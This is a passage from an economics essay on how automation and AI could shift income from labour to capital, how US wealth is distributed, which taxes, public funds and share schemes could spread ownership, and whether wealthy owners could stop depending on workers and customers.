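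Market power is another possible explanation for the fall in the labour share. A markup is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds its cost, and De Loecker and colleagues found that the average American markup rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. If all of the extra markup had become profit, the labour share would have fallen by a quarter, from 64 percent to about 48, but it was actually about 57 percent in the 15 years or so before 2024, according to Conversable Economist (2024). Part of the extra markup presumably pays for overheads, including the salaries of managers and researchers.

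Markups are also difficult to measure. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) gives a case where the same assumption about production yields a markup of 43 or 11 percent, depending on which costs are counted. Most firms own their equipment instead of renting it, so researchers have to estimate what the equipment costs the firm to use. If they set that cost too low, or overlook intangible assets such as brands, they mistake an ordinary return on investment for monopoly profit.

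Trade may explain part of the first drop. When an American company moves its most labour-intensive work to a country with lower wages, the work that stays has a lower labour share. Elsby and colleagues considered this a leading explanation. The timing is plausible, because China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. But as Lyu notes, trade can't explain why the labour share also fell in countries that received the work.

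The remaining explanation is that workers have lost bargaining power. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein sees the fall in labour's share of income as a sign that politics, the tax code and financial markets favour owners, though he acknowledges that some of it is a mechanical effect of taxes. Unions have declined in the United States, but Elsby and colleagues found only weak evidence that this lowered the labour share. The Chinese minimum wage results suggest that protecting workers' pay doesn't always protect their share of income.

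Grossman and Oberfield observe that the published explanations, taken together, account for the decline in labour's share of income "many times over". One reason is that they overlap. A company that automates its warehouses, undersells its competitors, raises its markup and then buys parts from abroad would be evidence for four of the explanations. The shift of output towards firms that use little labour is well documented in American manufacturing, but it is still unknown how much of that shift automation caused. The decline therefore gives the second link some support but doesn't establish it.

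### Could the labour share fall to zero?

In December 2025, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that under full automation the labour share would eventually approach zero. They first reject the French economist Thomas Piketty's view that capital has substituted easily for labour for centuries. If it had, countries with more capital per worker would tend to have larger capital shares, but they tend to have smaller ones. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour. If a firm had 1,000 robots and 100 workers, and each robot could do the work of one worker, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Inventors mostly made workers more efficient instead, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

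While machines needed people to run them, each additional machine was worth less than the one before, like the third hammer in Trammell's example. Robots and computers that could do every job would stay useful as their number grew, so their owners' income could keep growing until wages were a negligible part of total income.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the capital share could rise a long way but thinks they jump too quickly to the endpoint. The essay distinguishes three scenarios:

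| Scenario | What happens | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| A. Historical | Machines and people complement each other | Stable at 30 to 40% |
| B. Transition | Machines replace people easily, but accumulation eventually stops | Perhaps 50 to 80% |
| C. Endpoint | Capital accumulates without limit | Approaches 100% |

Investors keep accumulating capital only as long as the return covers depreciation plus a few percent a year for postponing their consumption. Scenario C requires the return on an additional machine to stay above this minimum no matter how many machines already exist.

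The small economy from the section on self-reproducing machines shows how demanding that is. Owners there receive 40 percent of the $50 that $100 of capital produces each year, so an extra dollar of capital at first yields 20 cents a year. If savers want a 3 percent return after replacing the 10 percent of capital that wears out each year, they keep investing until the yield falls to 13 cents. At an elasticity of 1.5, that happens when capital has grown to 3.2 times its original amount and the capital share has reached 50 percent, which is scenario B. Accumulation would continue forever only if the elasticity were above about 3.1.

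Albrecht's most original objection is that the rapid progress allowing machines to replace people also raises depreciation, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. An AI chip might lose 5 percent of its value a year through physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent because better chips appear. If depreciation in the small economy rose from 10 to 30 percent, investors would need a yield of 33 cents. They would let the capital stock shrink to about a third of its original size, and the capital share would fall to 31 percent. The effect is milder in Bayraktar's model, where the capital stock ends up a fifth smaller when firms automate as much as they want.

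This objection is much stronger against easy substitution than against full automation. If machines could do every job in the small economy, an extra dollar of capital might always yield 50 cents, as the average dollar does, well above the required 33. The true yield would be lower, because replacing all the workers takes additional machines. Binder's calculation includes those machines, and capital still grows by more than half each year after replacing what wears out. It could lose another 20 or 30 percent a year to obsolescence and keep growing. Also, only part of the capital stock ages as fast as AI chips, since buildings and power lines don't become obsolete in three years.

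Albrecht also considers several meanings of "robots building robots": machines that need fewer people, machines that get around shortages of energy and materials, and machines that are cheaper to make or easier to move. All of them make scenario C more likely. But scenario C requires the yield to stay high forever, and limits on land or ore could eventually lower it. Even then, the labour share might be so small by the time growth stopped that it would make little difference to workers whether it was 2 percent or zero.

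Albrecht describes perfect substitution as another route to a zero labour share of income, in which labour becomes worthless however much capital there is. In the simplest model of perfect substitution, though, a person can still earn what an equivalent machine costs. If a robot did an hour's work for $5, people could find jobs at just under $5 an hour. Their share of income would approach zero only as the robots multiplied, so this route also requires capital to keep accumulating.

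### Where narrow automation fits

Narrow automation leaves some tasks that only people can do at a competitive cost. As long as those tasks matter to production, scenario C can't happen, and scenario B fits best. Trammell and Patel agree, writing that if AI raised productivity enormously but some important goods still required labour, demand for labour would go "off the charts" and the labour share could even rise.

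The labour share could still fall a lot on the way there. In the rough estimate for an economy of machine-building industries, people would still have to do about a third of the work they do now. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one, the labour share would then drop from about 53 to 17 percent. If output also tripled, average pay would be roughly what it is today, while owners' total income would be more than five times higher. Once labour ran short, firms would compete for people who could do the remaining tasks, which would push the labour share up again if the elasticity were below one.

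Workers could lose that protection if engineers kept automating the remaining tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the capital share approaches 100 percent even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, because machines take over new tasks faster than spending shifts towards the work people still do. This process would start with narrow automation and end with something close to human-level AI.

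*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) is more reassuring about pay. In its model, better AI lowers wages only if it substitutes for labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates are based on past machines, so they are a better guide to narrow automation than to human-level AI.

A stable labour share wouldn't guarantee that most workers do well, because the remaining tasks may suit only some of them. In Bayraktar's model, high-skilled workers end up earning almost eleven times as much from their work as low-skilled workers. If narrow automation left employers competing for repair technicians and engineers but not for machine loaders, workers as a group could still receive half of all income while many people's wages fell.

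## Who owns the machines, and how ownership could be spread

A higher capital share makes incomes more unequal only if capital is distributed more unequally than wages. Suppose a country's income is $100 and the richest tenth receive 25 percent of all wages. The table shows the richest tenth's income under three patterns of capital ownership as the capital share rises from 40 to 60 percent.

| Richest tenth's part of all capital | Their income at a 40% capital share | Their income at a 60% capital share |
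|---|---|---|
| 75% | $45 | $55 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 |
| 10% | $19 | $16 |

In the first row, the richest tenth start with 75 percent of the $40 that goes to capital and 25 percent of the $60 that goes to labour, or $45 in all. When their income rises to $55, everyone else's falls from $55 to $45. The average income in the richest tenth rises from 7.4 to 11 times the average outside it. If automation also raised total income by more than 22 percent, everyone else would together have more money than before.

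In the last row, everyone owns the same amount of capital. The richest tenth's share of income then falls as the capital share rises, because their high wages make up less of total income.

Meade used the same arithmetic in 1964. When capital's share of income rises, the top group's share of all income rises by that increase multiplied by the gap between the group's share of capital income and its share of wages. Meade assumed that the top 1 percent in Britain received 47 percent of capital income and 6 percent of wages, so a ten-point rise in the capital share would add 4.1 points to their share of all income. Moll and colleagues put the American figures for 1980 at roughly 20 and 5 percent, so the same rise would add only 1.5 points.

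### Who owns American wealth

The Federal Reserve surveys American families' finances every three years. Michael Barr, one of its governors, presented the latest results, for 2025, in a speech in November 2026. The table gives his figures as EconoTimes reported them.

| Group | Share of household wealth |
|---|---|
| Richest tenth | nearly three quarters |
| Richest 1% | about a third |
| Richest 0.1% | one sixth |
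| 400 richest people | roughly 4% |
| Bottom half | about 2% |

The richest 1 percent own nearly $60 trillion. A household needs $16.3 million to be in that group, while the median household has $215,000. The figure for the 400 richest is a rough estimate that combines the survey with a Forbes list. The survey also leaves out future Social Security payments, which matter most to poorer families, so it somewhat overstates how unequal people's resources are.

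What people own matters as well as how much. Middle-class families hold most of their wealth in their homes, which don't earn more when a factory buys robots. Company shares do, and they are even more unequally owned. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent held 54 percent of publicly traded shares owned by American households in 2023, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. That leaves 6 percent for households between the middle and the top tenth. Barr's figure for this group is 17 percent, possibly because it includes shares in retirement accounts. By either figure, the millions of small investors own only a small part of the machines.

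A separate Federal Reserve series shows wealth becoming more concentrated. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) puts the top 1 percent's share at 31.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains. The share has since reached 32.5 percent, the highest since the series began in 1989 (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). A fall in stock prices could reverse some of this rise. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026).

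Incomes, by contrast, became slightly more equal. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation between the last two surveys, while the mean fell 6 percent. But the surveys record the previous year's income, so the comparison is between 2021 and 2024. Many investors sold shares at a large profit in 2021, which probably inflated top incomes in the earlier survey.

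### Why large fortunes grow faster

Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do and tend to earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to large investors' ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments.

Small differences in returns and saving rates can greatly widen wealth gaps over a generation. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 6 percent a year and reinvests four fifths of the return. Another has $100,000, earns 4 percent and reinvests half. After 30 years the first family has $40.8 million and the second has $181,000, so the ratio between them has grown from 100 to 225. If the second family also saves $5,000 a year from its wages, it ends up with $384,000, and the ratio is only 106. Saving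 from wages therefore greatly slows the concentration of wealth. In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), wage earners who buy shares likewise keep wealth from piling up without limit at the top. Automation that lowers pay weakens this effect well before machines can do all jobs.

Some of the best investments are closed to small savers. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise mainly to technology that outsiders find hard to value. Large investors can pay experts to examine a private company's research, which someone with $500 to invest can't afford to do.

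Two companies that went public in 2026 show how much wealth can build up before the public can buy shares. Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports that SpaceX's first days of trading in June made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire. When the AI company Anthropic went public in November, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, an average of about $82 million each. The total was about as much as the combined net worth of the bottom third of American households, some 45 million families, according to a chart by the financier Steven Rattner described in Herbst's *Fourteen to One* (2026). The bottom third's combined net worth is so low because net worth subtracts debts, and about a quarter of Americans have a net worth of zero or less.

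New fortunes of this kind also displace old ones. If founders keep overtaking heirs, wealth can stay concentrated without staying in the same families. Inheritance, by contrast, keeps wealth within families. *The Great Income Divide*, an older commentary from Brookings, adds that rich people increasingly marry each other and often have few children, so each child inherits more. Much wealth is about to be passed on, since families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group in the United States, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026).

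### How automation can raise the return on wealth

The opening example kept ownership the same while the capital share rose. In the theory of Moll and colleagues, automation also makes ownership more concentrated.

Automation makes firms want more capital. Somebody has to save to provide it, and young people start out with wages but no assets. Firms must therefore offer a higher return to get people to save more. That higher return lasts, and people who already have assets grow richer faster. In the model, the return settles at

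return on wealth = ρ + p × σ × net capital share

Here ρ is the return people require just for waiting, p is the yearly chance that a fortune ends and its owner's successor starts again from nothing, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that starts low and ends high. The net capital share is the capital share after depreciation. With the paper's values for 1980, the return is 3.85% + 3.85% × 3 × 0.23, or about 6.5 percent. If the net capital share rose by ten percentage points, the return would be about 7.7 percent.

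That extra percentage point has a large effect at the top, because the longest-lasting fortunes earn it for decades. If relative wages are held fixed, a ten-point rise in the net capital share multiplies the top 1 percent's share of income by 1.58 and doubles the top 0.1 percent's share. If the top 1 percent began with 10 percent of all income, they would end up with about 16 percent, compared with 11.5 percent under Meade's arithmetic, which leaves the ownership of capital unchanged.

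The 2019 draft of the paper applies the theory to the automation of routine American jobs, such as assembly work and record keeping, from 1980 to 2014. Machines cut the cost of each task they take over by 30 percent, and the capital share before depreciation rises from 34.5 to about 43 percent. In the long run, output is 11 percent higher than it would have been without this automation, but the average wage is 2 percent lower. Wages near the 25th percentile fall by about 10 percent. Incomes rise by about 30 percent for the top 1 percent and 50 percent for the top 0.1 percent.

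None of this requires human-level AI, because people in the model always keep some tasks and the machines are the ordinary software and equipment of the past 40 years. But the size of the results depends on assuming that automating routine jobs caused the entire fall in the labour share since 1980. Trade, market power and accounting changes probably explain some of that fall, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

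The evidence on returns is mixed. The inflation-adjusted interest rate on safe American government bonds fell from about 8 percent in 1980 to around zero in 2014, which seems to contradict the theory. Moll and colleagues reply that wealthy people own businesses more than bonds. The after-tax return on American business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1980 and 2017, and the return on privately owned businesses rose from 13 percent in 1980 to an average of 17 percent between 1990 and 2015. Growing market power would also raise these returns, so the figures are better evidence for a link between returns and inequality than for automation as the cause of the higher returns.

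### Trammell and Patel's projection

Trammell and Patel ask what would happen to ownership under full automation, when machines can produce every good or a close substitute for it and capital is abundant. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

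If nearly all income came from capital and everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer families own houses and richer ones own companies, and the coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income coefficient might settle at around 0.95, a figure they use as an illustration and did not derive from a model, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

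In practice some people would save more and earn more than others, so inequality would keep growing. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, or to the most patient of their heirs. Someone who spent an inheritance could never earn it back by working. Machines would also do the work of entrepreneurs, so new founders would no longer displace old families. Poor countries would stop catching up, because they have grown mainly by giving better equipment to workers whose labor had been poorly used.

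These last steps need full automation. With narrow automation, adding capital eventually lowers the return on capital and raises the pay of the people who are still needed. Those people can save, and some can start companies. But the rich already save more, earn more on their savings and get into private companies early. Narrow automation would strengthen these advantages by raising the capital share, which would push inequality towards a higher level without making it grow forever.

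### Where each remedy acts

Proposals to spread the gains act at different points in this process.

| Remedy | Who pays first | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots or AI use | Firms that buy machines or AI services | How fast firms automate |
| Tax on capital | Owners of wealth | How fast fortunes grow |
| Tax on inheritances | Heirs to large estates | How much wealth passes down in a family |
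| Tax on land and resources | Landowners, mining and oil companies | Who receives the rent |
| Public investment fund | Whoever provides the money to buy the assets | Who owns capital |
| Universal payment | Taxpayers, or a public fund | Income, but not ownership |
| Wider share ownership | Governments, employers or existing shareholders | Who owns capital |

The people who pay first may not bear the cost in the end. A firm may pass a tax on to customers through higher prices, or to workers through lower pay.

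### Taxes on robots and AI use

A modest robot tax would mainly stop so-so technologies, which barely save money and add little to output anyway. The $325,000 robot cell from the earlier cost example costs about $28 an hour on two shifts, compared with $37.37 for a worker. A 10 percent tax on its price would add about $1.60 an hour, and the owner would still buy it. The tax would have to exceed 57 percent before the worker became cheaper.

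A robot tax would raise very little money. If all 38,500 robots that American factories installed in 2025 had been part of such cells, a 10 percent tax would have brought in $1.25 billion, less than $4 per American. Fixed machines and software cause much of the job displacement, but it is hard to write a law that taxes a bottling line as a robot and exempts a forklift.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find a case for a temporary tax on robots to help people who trained for routine jobs and are too far into their careers to switch. Once these people have retired, the best tax in the model is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations. This result assumes that other occupations remain, as they would with narrow automation.

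By 2026, the American debate had moved from robots to AI. Wossnig lists several proposals with named sponsors:

- The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the small piece of text that an AI model processes.
- Mallory McMorrow, as a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a "Token Tax" to pay for an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on the energy that data centres use.
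- Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, with the money reserved for displaced workers.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of AI models.

The reasoning behind these proposals is that taxes make up about a third of what a worker costs in developed countries. If AI does the job instead, that money becomes profit, which governments tax less. The writer Dave Friedman objects that AI companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce their tax bill without doing less work. The price per token has also fallen roughly 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fixed charge equal to 1 percent of the price would be twice the price a year later. Weinberg's and Amodei's versions avoid both problems because they take a percentage of money instead of a fixed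 amount per token. Friedman's other objection, that a tax on American providers favours foreign ones, still applies to them. All the token and revenue proposals would also miss most factory machinery, so they fit office work better than the robots in the first link of the argument.

### Taxes on capital and inheritances

Trammell and Patel favour a tax on capital, agreed between countries, with rates that rise with wealth. Such a tax would directly slow the compounding of wealth. If the $10 million family in the earlier example paid 2 percent of its wealth in tax each year and kept spending the same share of its wealth, its fortune would grow by 2.8 percent a year instead of 4.8 percent. After 30 years it would have about $23 million instead of $40.8 million.

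Albrecht argues that workers would pay much of a capital tax as long as production needs workers. If the tax pushes the return on savings below what savers want, they save less, and owners stop replacing some worn-out machines. Workers with fewer machines produce less, so their pay falls. This continues until capital is scarce enough to bring savers' after-tax return back to its old level.

The small economy used earlier illustrates the size of these effects. Its elasticity of substitution is one, and its savers want 3 percent a year after replacing worn-out capital. If the government takes half of the net return, capital has to earn 6 percent before tax. In the long run, the capital stock shrinks by 29 percent, and both output and wages fall by 13 percent. For every $100 of original output, workers lose $7.80 in wages and the tax raises $6.50. Even if workers received all of the revenue,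 they would be worse off.

The result depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return. If they kept the same amount of capital whatever it earned, the tax would raise $4.60, wages wouldn't change, and workers could receive the whole sum. Moll and colleagues assume a response between these extremes and say that much of the evidence suggests savers respond less than they assume. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018), in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, studied thousands of changes in local business taxes in Germany and found that workers bore about half the burden. A firm can leave a German town more easily than a country, so a national tax might fall less heavily on workers.

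Another reply is that some profit isn't a reward for saving. If a company charges high prices because it has no competitors, a tax on the extra profit gives nobody a reason to build fewer machines. But this profit is hard to tell apart from an ordinary return, as the dispute over markups shows.

Albrecht also points to a tension in Trammell and Patel's case. Capital can multiply without limit only if people keep saving and investing as it grows, but capital that responds so readily to returns also shrinks readily when governments tax it. Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would slow growth, and would do so more under full automation than today, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality. Full automation would also leave hardly any wages for the tax to reduce, so Albrecht's objection is strongest under narrow automation, which matters sooner.

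Avoidance appears to be a serious problem for wealth taxes. Brülhart and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, compared Swiss cantons and found that lowering the tax by one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. About a quarter of that came from people moving between cantons, and much of the rest probably came from more honest declarations. Swiss banks did not report their customers' wealth to the tax office, so the effect should be smaller where banks do.

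In Wossnig's simulation, a wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15, a far more equal distribution than in any real country. The finding that the tax reduces inequality is more believable than the size of the reduction. One reason the reduction is so large is that avoidance is mild in the model. A 2 percent tax shrinks declared wealth by only about 1.5 percent, apart from any money that moves abroad.

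Inheritance taxes may do less to discourage saving, since Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of the money people leave behind is simply what they hadn't spent when they died. The American estate tax does little to break up fortunes below the very top. In 2026 it exempts the first $15 million per person, so a married couple with $16.3 million, the threshold for the top 1 percent, can leave everything to their children without paying it. Very rich families can also use trusts that keep wealth together for generations.

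### When capital moves abroad

Owners can send new investment to a country with lower taxes without moving there. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all new money in the other country, it takes about a decade for the investor to have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax. If capital earned 100 percent a year, as it might under full automation, it would take no more than a year.

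With narrow automation, factories still need skilled people nearby, so a country that has them can tax capital somewhat more than its neighbours do. Full automation would remove this main reason to keep factories there, because robot factories could run where nobody lives.

Governments can also work together. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its bank secrecy. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 percent minimum tax on large companies' profits, though a deal in January 2026 exempted American companies from its main provisions. Albrecht adds that even a perfect agreement would not stop people from saving less. Trammell and Patel fear that, under full automation, a country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it outgrew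 all the others and no longer had to fear sanctions.

Taxing the owners is harder in a country that imports its machines. If a British company pays a large fee to an American owner for the use of AI, a British wealth tax can't reach that owner. Wossnig finds that corporate, robot and token taxes also miss most of the fee, and that a tax on the foreign company's local revenue, or on the payment as it leaves the country, works better. In the simulation, which assumes AI software with a lasting monopoly, foreigners end up owning about 70 percent of the country's capital if the government does nothing. A factory that buys robot arms from several competing makers doesn't pay a monopoly fee, so the problem would be smaller with most of today's industrial machinery.

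### Land, public funds and universal payments

Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. The same is true of ore and oil in the ground, although heavy taxes can discourage companies from looking for more. But the rent available to tax is limited. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of the world's income, or more if city land is included. In the United States, a tax that took an entire 5 percent of output would raise about $4,500 per person a year.

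Norway and Alaska turned resource income into lasting public wealth. Norway taxes oil companies heavily and invests the proceeds in foreign shares, bonds and property. At the end of 2024, its fund was worth about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $310,000 per Norwegian, and owned about 1.5 percent of all listed shares in the world. The government spends money from the fund on public services and aims to use no more than about 3 percent of the fund a year. Norwegians therefore benefit when companies abroad replace workers with machines, though no citizen owns a share of the fund that they could sell.

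Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund that was worth about $80 billion in mid-2024, or $108,000 per resident. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. State politicians set the amount, and a larger dividend leaves less money for schools and roads.

Both funds started with a natural resource, but a fund meant to own machines would need money from elsewhere. If it gave each American as much as Alaska's gives each Alaskan, it would hold about $37 trillion, a fifth of the country's household wealth. A government could raise the money through taxes, or borrow it and hope that the shares earn more than the interest. It could also require large companies to issue new shares to the fund. If each company issued 1 percent more shares every year, the fund would own 18 percent of each company after 20 years.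 Existing shareholders would pay, much as they would with a capital tax, and Albrecht's objection would apply to new investment.

A universal payment gives everyone money whether or not they work. It doesn't require a fund, but it needs a steady source of income. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of national output. Wossnig finds that if a government promises a universal income without enough taxes to cover it, its debt grows out of control.

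Alaska provides the best long-run evidence on how such payments affect work. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had followed similar trends. It found no fall in total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. But a payment of $1,000 or $3,000 a year is too small to live on, so larger payments might have different effects. In a recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group.

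Payments do little to change ownership. The same trial had almost no effect on people's net worth. In Wossnig's simulation, a universal income funded by an income tax leaves wealth about as concentrated as before. Recipients would get a share of what the machines produce, but only while the government kept paying.

### Spreading shares directly

The United States has begun a small experiment in wider share ownership. Under a law passed in 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turns 18. The grants cost about $3.6 billion a year, compared with the nearly $60 trillion in wealth that the richest 1 percent own.

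Families can add up to $5,000 a year to the account. A child whose parents contribute the full amount every year would have about $143,000 at 18, so the accounts could widen the gap between children even though every child gets the same grant. A government could narrow the gap by giving larger grants to children from poorer families, as Trammell and Patel suggest when they propose subsidising small inheritances.

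Companies can also pay workers partly in shares. Anthropic's employees became rich this way, but most workers don't have an employer whose value multiplies within a few years. If the company fails, workers lose both their jobs and the savings they hold in its shares, so a broadly diversified fund is safer for most people.

Making it easier to invest in private companies would help people who already have savings. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for firms to go public, taxing firms more if they stay private, and letting some banks invest deposits in a wider range of assets. The last would shift risk to taxpayers, who would have to cover insured banks' losses. None of the three would do much for the 42 percent of Americans who owned no shares in 2022, because they would first need money to invest.

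## Whether a wealthy group could supply itself

Owning the machines isn't enough to free a group from needing other people. The last step in the argument therefore requires decoupling, which means that a group meets its needs while employing, selling to and relying on the wider population very little. Writers have warned for decades that the rich are withdrawing from society, but the early warnings were about where rich people live and which taxes they resist paying.

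### From private streets to robot factories

In 1991 the political economist Robert Reich, later US secretary of labor, accused the best-paid fifth of Americans of a "secession of the successful". These households paid for private roads, pools and guards, and withdrew their money from public ones. Evan McKenzie recounts the charge in a chapter of McCarthy, Ingram and Moody's *Land and the City* (2015). Private communities housed 2.1 million Americans in 1970 and 63.4 million, about a fifth of the population, in 2012.

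That number overstates the withdrawal because it includes ordinary condominiums and private communities that some local governments require developers to build. Those governments require them because the residents pay taxes for services they don't use. David Boaz of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered Reich in *Opting Out of Government Failure* (1995), whose title attributes the withdrawal to government failure.

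In *The Work of Nations*, Reich (1991) divides workers into routine producers, in-person servers such as shop staff, and "symbolic analysts" such as engineers, consultants and film directors. The symbolic analysts were getting richer because they could sell their skills worldwide. They lived apart from other Americans, but most of them worked for a living and needed customers everywhere. They also needed people to guard their gated communities.

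Peter Frase's essay *Four Futures* (2011) starts from machines that do all the work. What follows depends on whether resources are plentiful and whether society is equal:

| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| Equal society | Communism | Socialism |
| Society with a ruling elite | "Rentism", in which owners live on licence fees for designs | "Exterminism", in which the elite no longer needs the poor and fears them |

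Frase points out that workers and owners depend on each other under capitalism, because workers need wages and owners need someone to run the factory. Full automation ends the owners' dependence on workers. A Commonweal review of the book Frase later developed from the essay illustrates the difference with two films. In *The Hunger Games*, the rulers live far from the provinces but must keep the workers there alive because they need their labour. In *Elysium*, the rich have moved to space and can leave everyone else to die.

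Ben Tarnoff argued in a 2017 Guardian essay that mass automation would cut the last tie between capital and labour. Slashdot's *Robots Won't Just Take Our Jobs* quotes his prediction that today's America would look like "an egalitarian utopia by comparison". Tarnoff added that the economic data did not yet show large-scale automation.

Frase and Tarnoff both have in mind machines that leave people nothing to do. Narrow automation cuts some ties and barely touches others.

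### The work owners would still have to buy

Narrow automation reduces a wealthy group's need for workers most in factories and on farms. Plants like the one in Drachten already run with few people, and on grain farms a few people with large machines can work thousands of acres. Owners would still need attendants and technicians, as well as pickers if they wanted soft fruit such as strawberries.

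Construction and repair change much less, for the reasons given earlier. A rich group could put off new construction for years, since it already has houses and factories, but not repairs, because a failed water pump has to be fixed within days.

In medicine, software can read scans and suggest diagnoses, and machines can run blood tests, but people still perform surgery, deliver babies, and wash and lift patients who can't move. Some demand for human workers might survive even if robots could do the work. Frase suggests that rich people might hire servants as a mark of status, as in nineteenth-century England. But these servants would have much less bargaining power than surgeons, because their employers could do without them.

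Current AI is removing human work fastest in engineering and research. It can write control software, search through designs and do much of the mathematics. With narrow automation, a small number of people who are hard to replace still have to find out why a new alloy cracks, get a pilot plant running and decide which experiment to try next.

Narrow automation would mainly free owners from needing large numbers of people with common skills. They would still need a smaller number of people whose skills take years to learn.

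### Whether owners would run out of customers

A commenter on the Slashdot summary objected that people without wages can't buy what the robots make, an objection Berg and colleagues tried to answer with their model. The commenter added that rich people buying from each other wouldn't provide the scale that makes automation worthwhile. The first point is mistaken, but the second is a serious problem.

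Suppose a farm produces $100 of food a day. The owner pays the workers $60, which they spend on the food, and keeps the other $40. Then machines take over the work at no extra cost. The owner loses $60 in sales but saves $60 in wages, and eats as well as before. Selling food to the workers was useful to the owner only because they gave labour in return. The land and machines that used to feed the workers are now free for other uses. The owner might grow grapes and trade the wine to another owner whose robots build yachts.

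Frase asks why owners would sell anything if their machines could make whatever they wanted. One answer is that owners would still need to trade with each other, because no single owner would have the rights to every design and each would need income to pay the others.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, an essay that assumes AI can do all work, answers the objection differently. The government could tax the machines' output and pay welfare, and people without jobs would spend the money on what the machines make. This would preserve mass markets, but only as long as the government chose to pay.

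The objection is much stronger for individual firms. Suppose a phone maker spends $10 billion a year on design and on running its factories, however many phones it makes. That comes to $100 per phone if it makes 100 million a year, and $10,000 if it makes one million. Shares in firms like this would lose most of their value if the mass market disappeared, and such shares make up much of what rich people own. A smaller market also spreads the cost of integrating a robot cell over fewer units.

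In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models how owners would respond to losing customers through automation if they controlled policy. People in the model buy one of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. For each good, one owner has a modern factory that needs ordinary workers and skilled staff. When AI replaces the skilled staff, owners save on salaries, but the middle class that earned them disappears, along with the market for goods that only the middle class could afford. Saint-Paul calls these goods luxuries, though they are mass-market products.

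An example with invented numbers shows how the owners' interests diverge. After AI arrives, every worker earns $100 a week from ordinary labour. Every good costs $5 to make and sells for $10, so each worker can afford ten a week. The government may tax profits and divide the money equally among the workers. The profits in the table are per worker per week, after tax.

| Tax on profits | Payment to each worker | Goods each worker buys | Profit on each of the first ten goods | Profit on the twelfth good | Profit on all goods |
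|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $5.00 | $0 | $50 |
| One third | $20 | 12 | $3.33 | $3.33 | $40 |

The owner of the twelfth good wants the tax, because without it there are no customers. If that owner alone set policy, they would choose AI plus a basic income just large enough for workers to buy twelve goods. If the government couldn't collect that much tax, they would rather block AI and keep the skilled jobs.

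The outcome changes when owners compete by offering money to politicians. The tax costs the makers of the first ten goods, the necessities, $16.67 per worker and brings the makers of the other two only $6.67, so the makers of necessities can outbid them. Saint-Paul finds that such lobbying drives redistribution to zero. If owners expected AI to lead to high taxes whatever they did, they would pay as a group to block it.

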